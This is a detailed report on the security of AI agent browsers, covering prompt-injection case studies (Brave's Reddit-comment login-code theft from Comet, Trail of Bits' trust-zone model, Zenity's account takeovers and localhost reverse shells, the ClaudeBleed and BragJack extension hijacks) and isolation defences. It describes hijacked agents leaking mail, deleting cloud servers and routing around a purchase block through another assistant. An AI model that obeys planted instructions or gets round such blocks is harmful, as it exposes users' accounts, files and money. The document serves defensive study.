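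| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The vendors had no common rule for which frames and tabs an agent could read. Copilot in Edge ignored all frames, even those from the same origin as the page, yet it read other tabs without asking. Comet read cross-origin frames but only same-origin tabs. The four products that read cross-origin frames were also the ones that could type into a page, and an attacker needs both abilities to steal data through a form.

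Some agents received different parts of a page in different ways. Atlas and Claude read the characters in a password field, which appear as dots on the screen but as text in the DOM, so they must have used more than a screenshot. Claude said it had read the DOM, though the researchers caution that agents do not always describe their own behavior accurately. Both agents missed text in a cross-origin frame that was out of view, which suggests that they received such frames only as images.

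Only Claude ran its own JavaScript in a page, including in cross-origin frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous ability in the study, because an agent that can add a script to a page can execute arbitrary code there. They attribute the difference to Claude being an extension with access to all domains. On their web page about the study, they warn users against Claude for Chrome in particular for this reason.

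The results show what the agents did, which may be less than they could do. The researchers tested each product by hand and recorded a "yes" if an agent did something even once, and a "no" only after at least three more attempts in new chats. A "no" might mean that the browser never gave the model the data, or that the model had the data but declined to use it. In early tests, Atlas in its normal mode sometimes included the contents of frames in its summaries, but later it consistently did not. The researchers suspect that this restriction was in the model, so a better-written injection might overcome it. The "no" for Firefox is more reliable because its prompt did not include the frames at all.

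### Theft, forged actions and shared memory

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used Atlas in agent mode to carry out the theft described earlier, in which an agent summarises a page and its frame and types the result into the attacker's form. They used only their own test pages. The attack worked whether the outer page or the frame was hostile.

The second version is probably more dangerous in practice, because it doesn't depend on a sensitive site allowing others to frame it. Websites commonly show other companies' ads in frames, and a hostile ad might even obtain what the user has typed into the surrounding page.

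Gemini in auto browse, Claude and Comet also met the conditions for this attack, since they could read the frame and type into the form. Their models' resistance to injection protected them, as all three ignored the simple instructions the researchers had planted. The researchers did not try to develop more sophisticated attacks. Six months later, as SC Media reported, researchers from the security company Zenity succeeded with injections against all three, though the reported attacks were of other kinds.

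An agent that can act on another origin can also forge the user's actions there, for example by submitting a form. The researchers demonstrated part of this with Claude. A frame contained instructions to change the page around it, and Claude used JavaScript to insert text into that page. The same-origin policy would have stopped the frame from doing this itself. The researchers had to confirm the action when Claude asked, so the test showed that the extension had the necessary access but not that a hostile page could use it unaided.

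Chat memory can carry information from one website to another without an injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined information from different sites in their memory of earlier conversations. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from several test pages. If Comet had earlier summarised a page with false information about Alice, its list might have included that too.

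The researchers describe a more serious version that they did not test. In it, a user visits a fake bank website that displays a false phone number, and the agent warns that the site is fraudulent. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's number, and the agent gives the false one because it no longer connects the number with the warning. This is plausible, since Atlas confused information from different tabs when the researchers tried to combine them through chat memory. Limiting which sites an agent may open would not prevent this if the false number is already in its memory.

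The researchers sent their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied by publication. OpenAI had a point, because the researchers used a simplified injection and a real attacker would need one that works on an ordinary user. But the study tested what the browser would still prevent after an injection succeeded, and Atlas did not stop the data from leaving.

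### What changed later in 2026

OpenAI has retired Atlas and no longer provides updates, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. An earlier notice on OpenAI's forum, *Atlas is scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026*, gave the date. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI's James Sun explained that persuading people to change browsers was much harder than adding features to the browsers they already used.

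OpenAI has divided Atlas's role among several products. The ChatGPT desktop app now has a built-in browser, agents can use another browser in the cloud, and the ChatGPT extension handles tasks in the user's own browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* listing in the Chrome Web Store, updated in December 2026, the extension has 11 million users and also works in Edge, Brave and Opera. It can act in the user's tabs in the background, including on websites that require a login, and can use local files if the user connects them.

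Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test this extension, so their results for Atlas don't show whether the extension would allow the same theft. The move changes which accounts an agent can reach. Atlas users had to sign in to websites in a new browser, and could choose not to sign in to some accounts. The extension works in a browser where the user may already be signed in to everything. Users can sign in separately in the desktop app's own browser, but according to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when an existing session there would be useful.

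Google brought auto browse to Android phones in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). It also launched the feature in India on computers and phones, according to Business Standard's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome with 'auto browse' in India*. In December, Google extended it to subscribers on its cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). The University of Washington tests covered only the Mac version.

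For most paying users, the Claude in Chrome side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Anthropic saves these conversations to the user's account, and the user can continue them on another device. In the tests, the extension did not appear to save its chats to the account. The panel starts in a mode that approves most actions automatically and asks the user about only some. Mac users can connect the password manager 1Password, which fills in login passwords directly. Anthropic says Claude never sees these passwords, which would be an improvement over typing them into a field that the extension can read.

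The evidence on the other products is thinner. In February, Copilot would not act on pages in Edge. By August it could evidently open web pages, because a malicious calendar invitation led it to open a hostile website in a demonstration that SC Media described. Comet could read and write files on the user's computer until Perplexity fixed a flaw that Zenity found. The Firefox results date from February, and Mozilla may have since given its assistant more abilities, as Google did with Gemini during the tests.

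## How a hijacked agent reaches other accounts, files and programs

An attacker who hijacks an agent through text on one page usually wants to reach something elsewhere, such as a login code, a file or a company's servers. Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated many ways to do this. Most start with text on a website or in a message, but a few start with another extension in the same browser.

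### From a Reddit comment to a mailbox

In July 2025, engineers at Brave found that a comment on Reddit could make Perplexity's Comet give away the user's Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing an agent of its own. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration in which the user opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet gave its model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions. The agent then did the following:

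1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there.
2. It entered that address on a Perplexity login page, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code. The instructions gave the login page's address with an extra dot after the domain name. Browsers treat this as a different domain, so the user's existing login didn't apply.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
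4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker could then read the reply and log in as the user, who had done nothing after the first click.

An emailed one-time code is supposed to prove that whoever is logging in controls the mailbox. The agent could supply the code because the mailbox was open in the same browser. Many other services email login codes or password-reset links, so the same attack could presumably reach other accounts. The attacker didn't need a server or any control over Reddit, because the comment thread carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

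The same-origin policy didn't prevent this, because the agent itself carried the information between the sites. The agent needed only the Reddit page for its task. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser summarising a Reddit discussion should be able to open a mailbox and send email.

Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the problem was gone. After publishing its findings a week later, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

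Perplexity probably already knew of the general weakness. Before launching Comet, it hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to test the browser's AI features. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the assistant. Perplexity has published an account of how it addressed the findings.

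### Trail of Bits' threat model

Trail of Bits also tested several other agentic browsers and used the results to build a general model of these attacks. It published the model in January 2026 in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which doesn't name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Readers therefore can't tell which browser had which flaw, or whether the vendors have fixed it.

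The model divides an agent's surroundings into four "trust zones". The chat context contains the conversation and the agent's other working data. The third-party servers usually run the language model. The browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else on the internet, including the attacker's pages and documents.

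Each of the agent's tools moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of movement that can violate the boundaries. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Brave's attack on Comet.

| Violation | What moves | Example in the Comet attack |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads the Reddit comment |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads the email address and the code |
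| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes something on a website or in the browser's records | The agent enters the address on the login page |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent posts the reply |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker change what the agent tells the user. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and in a gist, a text snippet shared on GitHub. The agent claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon and recommended a company that doesn't exist. If the user asked for a summary, the planted text also made the agent describe the document as something harmless.

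With INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN together, an attacker can log the user in to an account the attacker controls. The researchers built a page containing a link to such an account that signs in anyone who opens it, like the links some services email instead of asking for a password. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in. The user might then enter private information, thinking the account was their own. This attack works even if the agent never reads any private data.

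To steal data from another website, an attacker plants instructions in the agent's context (INJECTION), has the agent read private data from the site (CTX_IN) and has it send that data out (CTX_OUT). Trail of Bits had an agent open a page on a service where the user was signed in, find the user's name, put it into a web address and leak it by opening that address. Trail of Bits compares this attack to cross-site request forgery, because the browser automatically attaches the user's cookies. The attack goes further than ordinary forgery because the agent can also read the reply and pass it on.

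A page that doesn't seem to belong to any account can also reveal private data. In another test, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's city from the results, and sent it to the attacker.

Some of the browsers limited which addresses the agent could open, but the researchers found ways to leak data through approved sites. They had the agent open a nonexistent Wikipedia subdomain whose name included the stolen data. A computer has to look up a domain name before it can connect, and if the lookup isn't encrypted, anyone watching the network can read the name. They also had the agent enter stolen data into Google Search along with very unusual words. An attacker can watch for searches containing those words in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners how people find their sites.

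An attack can also stay within one website. The researchers sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected the names of contacts or excerpts from other messages. If the agent had a tool for interacting with the page, it could send these to the attacker through Instagram chat. Confining the agent to Instagram would not have prevented this. Trail of Bits compares the attack to persistent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker stores a script on a trusted site and it runs for everyone who views the page. It warns that a similar attack could work on any site that displays other users' content, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

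Many agentic browsers also run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security updates. An attacker could send the agent to a page that exploits a known bug to take over the browser itself. Trail of Bits mentions this risk but focuses on attacks that don't need such a bug.

### Account takeovers in Zenity's demonstrations

In August 2026, researchers from Zenity demonstrated attacks on five agentic browsers at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity sells security software for AI agents and, according to Zenity (2026), announced $125 million in new funding the same week. It therefore had a commercial reason to make the attacks look dramatic. In its summaries, Zenity reports what the researchers managed to do but not how many attempts they needed.

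The attack on Claude in Chrome began with one malicious email. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that when the user asked Claude to summarise the inbox, Claude sent the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker and shared the user's entire Google Drive. It also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, with a second copy of Claude resetting the passwords. According to SC Media, the agent could also get past two-factor authentication by waiting for the passcode to arrive by email. Brave had exploited the same weakness in Comet a year earlier.

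Zenity attributes much of the damage to Claude's ability to run JavaScript in any open page, the ability that had most worried Roesner and Kohlbrenner. The attack also worked in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

Two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas begin with a comment on X. In the first, which SecurityWeek describes, the user asks Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. A comment leads the agent to the attacker's page, and from there to WhatsApp's website, where it reads the contact list and sends every contact a phishing message from the user's account. Recipients are likely to trust the message because it comes from someone they know.

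In the second attack, Atlas put items in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, but not from asking Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Atlas asked, and Rufus placed it. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* acknowledges that OpenAI "clearly took security seriously" when it built Atlas.

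Zenity also found that attackers could plant false entries in the browser history, which some agents later read as facts about the user. According to SC Media, a malicious website does this by rapidly changing its address, so that the user appears to have visited many pages. The entries remain until the user clears the history, so, as with shared chat memory, they can mislead the agent long after the visit to the site. In Zenity's demonstrations, planted history led Edge's agent to leak the user's real browsing history, Atlas to add the attacker to a private code repository on GitHub, and Gemini in Chrome to delete running servers from the user's Amazon Web Services cloud account.

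### From the browser to files and local programs

Web pages can't open files on a user's computer, but the user can, by typing a file's location into the address bar. Comet's agent could do the same. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack in which the user asks Comet to accept a calendar invitation. Instructions hidden in the invitation send the agent to the attacker's website, which contains more instructions. The agent then browses the computer's folders, reads sensitive files and sends their contents to the attacker by loading an ordinary web page. Zenity (2026) reports that Comet still gave the user the expected response about the meeting.

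Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, meaning the user doesn't have to click on anything malicious. The user does have to ask the agent to handle the invitation, but that is a normal use of the product.

According to a timeline in *PerplexedBrowser*, which Khushal reposted on a security forum, Zenity reported the flaw in October 2025 and Perplexity issued a fix in January 2026. The fix blocked the agent from opening addresses that point to local files. Such a block should hold even when the agent has been misled, unlike an instruction to the model. But the filter blocked only certain ways of writing an address, and Zenity got around it twice, first with a different type of address that displays a file's source and then by adding a suffix that the filter didn't handle. Zenity reported both methods to Perplexity.

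The same invitation could also expose the user's passwords through 1Password's browser extension, which can show them or fill them in while it is unlocked. A hijacked Comet could use the extension to steal individual passwords or take over the whole 1Password account. According to SC Media, the researchers changed the account's master password and took the secret key needed to recover it. 1Password told Zenity that the cause was how Perplexity's browser ran its agent, and Zenity agrees that the attack didn't exploit a flaw in the password manager. The extension apparently treated the agent's actions as the user's, much as a website does when it receives a valid session cookie.

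A hijacked agent can also reach programs through localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to programs running on itself. Developers often run browser-based tools there, such as database managers. These tools can be very powerful, and many rely on being reachable only by someone using the computer, but an agent in the browser can reach them too.

In Zenity's demonstration, Comet opened localhost pages and used a local chat program to start a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge blocked localhost, but Zenity got around both blocks. Gemini then gave the attacker similar control through Jupyter, a program that runs code typed into a web page. Copilot corrupted a database through pgAdmin, a tool for managing databases. These attacks work only if the user is running such programs, so they threaten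 software developers more than most other people.

SC Media reported that Chrome with Gemini was the only product that "came out looking good". The researchers couldn't make Gemini tamper with local files, and they got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. Chrome may have been harder to attack than the other products, but the same researchers still made Gemini delete cloud servers and run code through Jupyter.

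Google was also the only vendor to patch every flaw that Zenity reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000. SC Media reports that the other vendors said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing. Zenity says some vendors regarded the behaviour as intended. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls access to localhost, files and scripts "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury, a founder of Zenity, means this as criticism, but it also helps explain the vendors' replies. If an agent is supposed to read email and act on what it finds, a vendor can patch one misuse, but the agent still has the ability that made it possible.

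In November 2025, SquareX, a browser security company, reported that Perplexity's Comet browser had a little-documented programming interface through which its built-in extensions could start programs on the user's computer. Browsers normally don't give extensions this power. SquareX demonstrated the danger with a malicious extension that impersonated one of Comet's own. Perplexity called the report false and said that the user would have to turn on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand. The two positions are partly compatible, because Perplexity's objection concerned how an attacker would get in, while SquareX was mainly concerned with what the interface allowed afterwards.

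### From another extension into the agent

An extension that changes a page's colours may have very few permissions, while Claude in Chrome, running in the same browser, can act on every website. If the colour extension can send instructions to Claude, it can use permissions that the user never granted it. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the agent in the position of Hardy's compiler.

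In May 2026, the browser-security company LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome. According to CyberScoop, any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could send hidden instructions to Claude in Chrome and take over the agent. Anthropic's extension accepted messages from scripts in the browser without checking who was running them. Anthropic released a patch, but AI Central's *open sesame* reports that it could be bypassed. LayerX sells protection against malicious extensions, so it benefits from attention to this risk.

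In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published a related technique called BragJack, which worked against Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The attacker first has to get the user to install a malicious extension. *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, notes that the extension needs only ordinary permissions to change pages and network requests. Weizman knew of no real attacks that used the technique.

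BragJack exploits browsers' trust in the vendors of their built-in assistants. In many of these assistants, the panel is partly a web page from the vendor, and the browser carries out commands from that page. In Chrome, a malicious extension weakened the protections on Gemini's page and replaced one of its scripts, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*. The attacker's code could then send Chrome the commands that normally come from Gemini, which allowed it to open local files, read pages, take screenshots and potentially use the camera and microphone.

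In this attack on Chrome, the attacker's code used the assistant's connection to the browser directly, without needing to deceive a language model, so training Gemini to resist injections would not have helped. The flaw has a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10. Google fixed it in Chrome 143 and paid $7,000 for the report. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, also published an account of the flaw, in which it promotes the company's own browser as a defence.

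In the other products, Weizman used the connection to give the agent a complete prompt. He calls this "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection. Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity web addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The malicious extension blocked the test site's normal redirect to the main site, added its own script to the page and sent the agent a prompt. Comet then opened the test account's mailbox, summarised the five latest emails and sent the summary to another address.

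Edge was harder to attack because Microsoft had separated Copilot's thinking mode from its acting mode. Weizman found that an extension could insert a prompt at a brief moment during the switch between modes, and he could then restore the agent's ability to act. Microsoft fixed this in Edge 150. Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five flaws, including $7,000 from Perplexity. When Хакер published its report, only the Chrome and Edge flaws had entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

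Marking web content as untrusted would not stop prompt forcing, because the attacker's prompt arrives through the channel meant for the user's requests. The browser or extension has to verify where the prompt came from. Conventional software can do this, so the flaws behind BragJack and ClaudeBleed should be easier to fix completely than prompt injection.

The need for a malicious extension makes these attacks less likely, but people do install such extensions. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov describes a group of 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and affected more than 260,000 users. The Chrome Web Store had marked several of them as "Featured". The extensions loaded much of their interface from the operator's server, so the operator could change how they behaved after Google had reviewed them. They could also send that server the text of the page a user was viewing, even if the page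 was behind a login. Zargarov doesn't report that they hijacked other agents.

### How often injections succeed

Apart from the attacks through other extensions, nearly all of these routes depend on a model following an injected instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal under particular test conditions. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, its tests showed that attackers could trick a browser agent into harmful actions nearly a quarter of the time, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. The company still described this as a meaningful risk. Both figures are now historical because Anthropic has since released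 several newer models.

Attacks can quickly become more successful when the attacker learns from failed attempts. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, used a language model to write malicious pages, observe how an agent reacted and produce new variations. All the agentic browsers and extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best failed in 58 to 74 percent of cases. In preliminary results, a powerful model found its first successful attack 3.3 times faster than smaller open models, so better models may help attackers as well as defenders.

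Cohen's figures and Anthropic's measure different things. Cohen's describe products after repeated attacks by an automated program, and a test with a fixed set of handwritten instructions would probably give much lower figures. Some attackers also have more information about their target. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes WebInject, a method that calculates small visual changes to a web page that steer the agent when it receives a screenshot. The method requires access to the agent's internal workings, so an attacker who can use a product only from outside can't apply it directly.

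The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. A vendor may scan pages for injections, hide parts of a page from the model, or block certain actions. *Harness Matters* (2026) notes that findings about attacks on web agents are often tied to specific agents. A success rate measured for a model in one product therefore doesn't show how the same model will perform in another. To interpret a rate, readers need to know how the attacker worked, how many attempts the attacker had, and which safeguards were on.

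Even a low rate of successful attacks adds up when an agent reads many hostile pages. If each hostile page has an independent chance p of hijacking the agent, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent after 10 hostile pages and 63 percent after 100. If p is 0.1 percent, it is about 10 percent after 100.

Most pages contain no injection, so an ordinary user faces a much lower risk. If, for illustration, one page in 1,000 contained an injection and each injection had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an agent would be hijacked about once in 100,000 pages. Someone whose agent reads 50 pages a day could expect this about once every five and a half years. But if a million people used the agent this way, there would be about 500 hijackings a day.

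The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which they often don't. An injection that fails once against a model may fail nearly every time, while a new wording that works may work against most people who use the same product. An attacker could test wordings on their own copy of the agent and publish only one that succeeds. An attacker who targets one person can also send them several emails or invitations, each with a different injection.

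The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that writes a wrong summary once in 10,000 attempts may be tolerable, but one that empties a bank account at the same rate probably is not. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that filters and similar defences usually make attacks less likely without eliminating whole classes of them, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company systems. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI, while still offering Atlas, had compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web and said that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

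## Giving the agent a separate browser

The simplest way to keep a misled agent out of a user's accounts is to run it in a browser where the user has never signed in. The agent can still read public pages, and if text on one of those pages hijacks the agent, it has no open mailbox to search. A separate browser reduces what an attacker gains when the model follows planted text, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow it.

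Developers can separate the agent's browser from the user's to different degrees. The table shows what a hijacked agent could reach under each arrangement, assuming the user has not signed in to anything new and there are no other safeguards.

| Arrangement | The user's existing logins | The user's files | Local programs and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second window | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser context | Yes, through the debugging connection | Yes | Yes |
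| Separate data directory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate operating-system account | No | Shared folders | Often |
| Virtual machine | No | Shared folders | Depends on its network settings |
| Remote browser | No | Files the user uploads or connects | No |

### Windows and browser contexts

A second ordinary window uses the same cookies as the first, so it doesn't separate the agent's browsing from the user's. An Incognito window starts without those cookies, and programs that automate Chrome can create a similar partition, called a browser context. Each context has its own cookies and its own local storage, where websites save other data.

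*When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Chrome's tools for coding agents, warns that browser contexts are not a security boundary. The developer's team added contexts to those tools for testing, such as debugging a chat application with two users signed in at once. All contexts belong to one running browser, and a program that controls it through the Chrome DevTools Protocol can list the tabs in every context and attach to any of them.

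Suppose a developer opens a clean context for an agent in the same browser they use for mail. Websites in the clean context can't read the mail cookies, but a hijacked agent that can send its own debugging commands can attach to the mail tab. A framework could prevent this by limiting the agent to a few commands that work only in its own context. The protection would then depend on the framework's code, since Chrome would still accept commands for the other contexts.

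The protocol also has no passwords or keys of its own. If a developer starts Chrome with a debugging port, any program on the computer can connect through that port. The connection address contains a random identifier, but Chrome gives the address to any local program that asks.

### Separate data directories

Chrome stores cookies, history and settings in a user data directory, with a subdirectory for each profile. According to Google's *Chrome flags*, a new user data directory makes Chrome behave like a fresh installation. The personal post recommends using a new directory, with its own Chrome process, wherever several people or automated jobs share a machine. With this setup, a debugging connection to the agent's Chrome doesn't reach the user's Chrome.

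Since version 136, Chrome's remote debugging switches have worked only with a separate directory like this. For automated browsing, Harris recommends Chrome for Testing, a separate version of the browser that accepts the switches as before.

The change surprised some developers. *Javascript Debugger*, a support page from the programming-tools company JetBrains, explains why Chrome opens without a developer's extensions and settings when the debugger starts. It suggests keeping the preferred settings in a separate custom directory. If the developer also signs in to websites there, a debugging program can use those logins, because Chrome's restriction covers only the default directory.

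Google's own server for coding agents can also give each copy of Chrome a temporary profile. Developers who connect the agent to their everyday browser have to approve the connection again after every disconnection or restart. Some have asked for Chrome to remember the approval, but the Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without letting any program on the machine easily access the user's data.

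A separate directory gives less protection to files and local programs. The agent's Chrome still runs under the user's account, so it can generally open the user's files and contact programs on localhost. Many coding agents can also run terminal commands, and the personal post notes that such an agent can read Chrome's cookie file directly from the disk, although encryption may make the copy hard to use. The post's claim that nothing in the debugging session can read the user's real profile may therefore be true of the browser, but not of an agent with terminal access.

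### Logged-out modes and built-in browsers

Some products offer this separation without requiring users to know what a data directory is. ChatGPT Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and signed in to accounts only with the user's specific approval. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* recommended this mode to reduce the harm if an attacker got past the other safeguards. OpenAI retired the mode along with Atlas.

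Its nearest successor on the desktop is the browser in the ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, this browser keeps its own state and doesn't use the user's Chrome profile. Users can still sign in to websites there, fill in saved passwords and install extensions, so it isn't a logged-out mode.

Anthropic added a similar browser to Claude Cowork in August 2026. It starts without the user's logins but can import them from another browser. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that the user chooses which sites' logins to import, and that banking, email and single sign-on sites are unchecked by default. These defaults are sensible because a mailbox or single sign-on account can give access to many other accounts. On Windows, Claude can import logins from Firefox but not from Chrome, possibly because App-Bound Encryption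 stops other programs from decrypting Chrome's cookies.

Any login the user imports or creates in this browser remains available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer. Anthropic strongly advises against using either this browser or Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data.

The choice of browser isn't always binding either. If the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one. A user who chose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from their accounts could find Claude working in their signed-in Chrome, if they have the extension installed. Claude asks before switching only if the user requested a browser by name for that task.

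### A separate account in Windows

An operating system can protect a user's files from an agent by running the agent under a different account. Microsoft's agent workspace does this for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows apps. *Experimental Agentic Features* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a workspace with its own account, Windows session and desktop, so the agent can work while the user does something else. A browser started under the agent's account would normally have none of the user's cookies.

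Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that the company will defend under its usual policy for security fixes. Microsoft would therefore presumably treat an escape from the workspace as a vulnerability. By contrast, an agent that moves between browser contexts is using the debugging protocol as its designers intended.

The agent can still reach some of the user's files. At first, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In preview versions from December 2025, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can always allow an agent access, decide each time or never allow it. These options apparently cover all six folders together, so an agent that needs one itinerary from Downloads may also get access to tax returns in Documents.

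Agents can also use any app installed for all users of the computer and any folder open to all accounts. A program listening on localhost will usually accept connections from every account, so a separate account may not stop attacks like Zenity's on Jupyter.

As of the December update, the workspace was an experimental preview and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone who used the computer. Microsoft warned that text planted in a document or on screen could still make an agent leak data or install malware.

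Microsoft has since released a second system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which developers can use to confine an agent or only the code it generates. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* described the goal as useful work without "the full authority of the user's session". The system became generally available in October, according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a forum copy of the company's announcement. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that the agent may use, and Windows blocks the rest. The agent can't change this list, so planted text can't make it grant itself more access.

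These containers vary in strength. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a range from separate processes and sessions to small virtual machines, which Microsoft was still planning in June. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session while its tools and code run in containers. How much this protects a browser agent would depend on whether the browser also runs in a container.

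### Virtual machines and remote browsers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An attacker who takes over its browser, and even its operating system, still needs a flaw in the virtual machine software to reach the real computer. Inside the virtual machine, localhost refers to the virtual machine itself, so the agent can't use that address to reach Jupyter or pgAdmin on the user's computer. The agent may still reach folders that the user shares with the virtual machine and, depending on its network settings, other devices in the home or office.

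Virtual machines use more memory and processing power than a separate account, which is one reason Microsoft gave for starting with the lighter workspace. Companies can also rent the machines. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026) describes Windows 365 for Agents, a service in public preview since May 2026 that runs agents on Windows computers in Microsoft's cloud. Administrators control them with Microsoft's existing tools for managing identities and devices. A hijacked agent can't search an employee's laptop, but it can still reach the company applications, files and systems it needs for its work.

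A remote browser also keeps the agent off the user's computer and local network. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a computer that OpenAI provides and has no access to the user's open tabs, saved passwords, cookies or extensions. But a provider can quickly add logins back. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that the browser worked only on public pages and that a task stopped if a website required a password or payment. On August 25, OpenAI added support for signing in, according to Notebookcheck.

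In the current version, when the agent reaches a login page, ChatGPT pauses and, after a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, shows the user a secure form. The user can also inspect the website's address. The password goes directly to the remote browser, so the model operating the browser never sees it and planted text can't make the model repeat it. But the agent then works in the signed-in session, which OpenAI says stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

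By default, ChatGPT also asks before visiting a new website, and it is designed to ask before making a payment or confirming a booking. The user can let it approve websites automatically or allow all websites, though OpenAI advises against allowing all of them. These checks matter more now that the browser can hold logins.

Remote browsers also have drawbacks. The provider's computers hold the user's sessions, and some websites block automated visitors from the cloud, although the same pages work on the user's own computer. OpenAI suggests that users open a blocked page in their own browser. If they then have an agent finish the task there, the agent is no longer separated from that browser.

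### Address limits and company policies

A developer or company can also restrict which addresses the agent's machine may contact. If a firewall or container allows only an airline's servers, a hijacked agent can't connect directly to the attacker's website, regardless of the model's output. Microsoft's containers can enforce such restrictions, and Google's team has confirmed address filtering for its coding-agent server, mainly because companies asked for it.

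Limiting which addresses an agent can visit works best for a narrow, repetitive job. An agent comparing hotels may need hundreds of websites that nobody can list in advance. An allowed website may also contain planted text in a review or an advertisement, and an attacker may be able to send data out through it, as Trail of Bits did with Google Search. If the agent's mail site is allowed, address limits can't distinguish reading one booking confirmation from forwarding the whole inbox, because both use the same mail server.

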